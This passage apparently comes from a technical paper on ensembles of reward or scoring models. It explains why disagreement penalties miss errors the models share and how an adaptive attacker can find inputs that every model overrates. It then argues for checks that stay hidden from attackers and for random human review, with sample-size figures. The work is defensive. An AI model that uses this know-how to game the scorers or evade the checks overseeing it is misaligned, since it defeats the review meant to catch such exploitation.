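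Lowering the score of answers on which the models disagree doesn't correct an error they fully share, because that error causes no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from the mean, and the results were usually close to those from the mean alone.

Afrin and Shihab's limit on overstated scores may not hold either. When an attacker adapts each attempt to earlier scores, the limit applies only if the group's average error stays centred on zero whatever the attacker has learned. That condition fails once the attacker finds a type of input that all the models overrate.

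An attacker who can see the results of an outside check can optimise against it too, although an exact checker with thorough tests would be hard to fool. It is safer to keep at least one check whose results attackers never see, and to use it on inputs that all the models approve as well as on those they disagree about.

Human review of a random sample of approved inputs can find attacks that score comparison misses. If 1% of the approved inputs are successful attacks and the reviewers can recognise them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are attacks, the chance falls to 26%, and the defender would need to sample about 3,000 inputs to get back to 95%.
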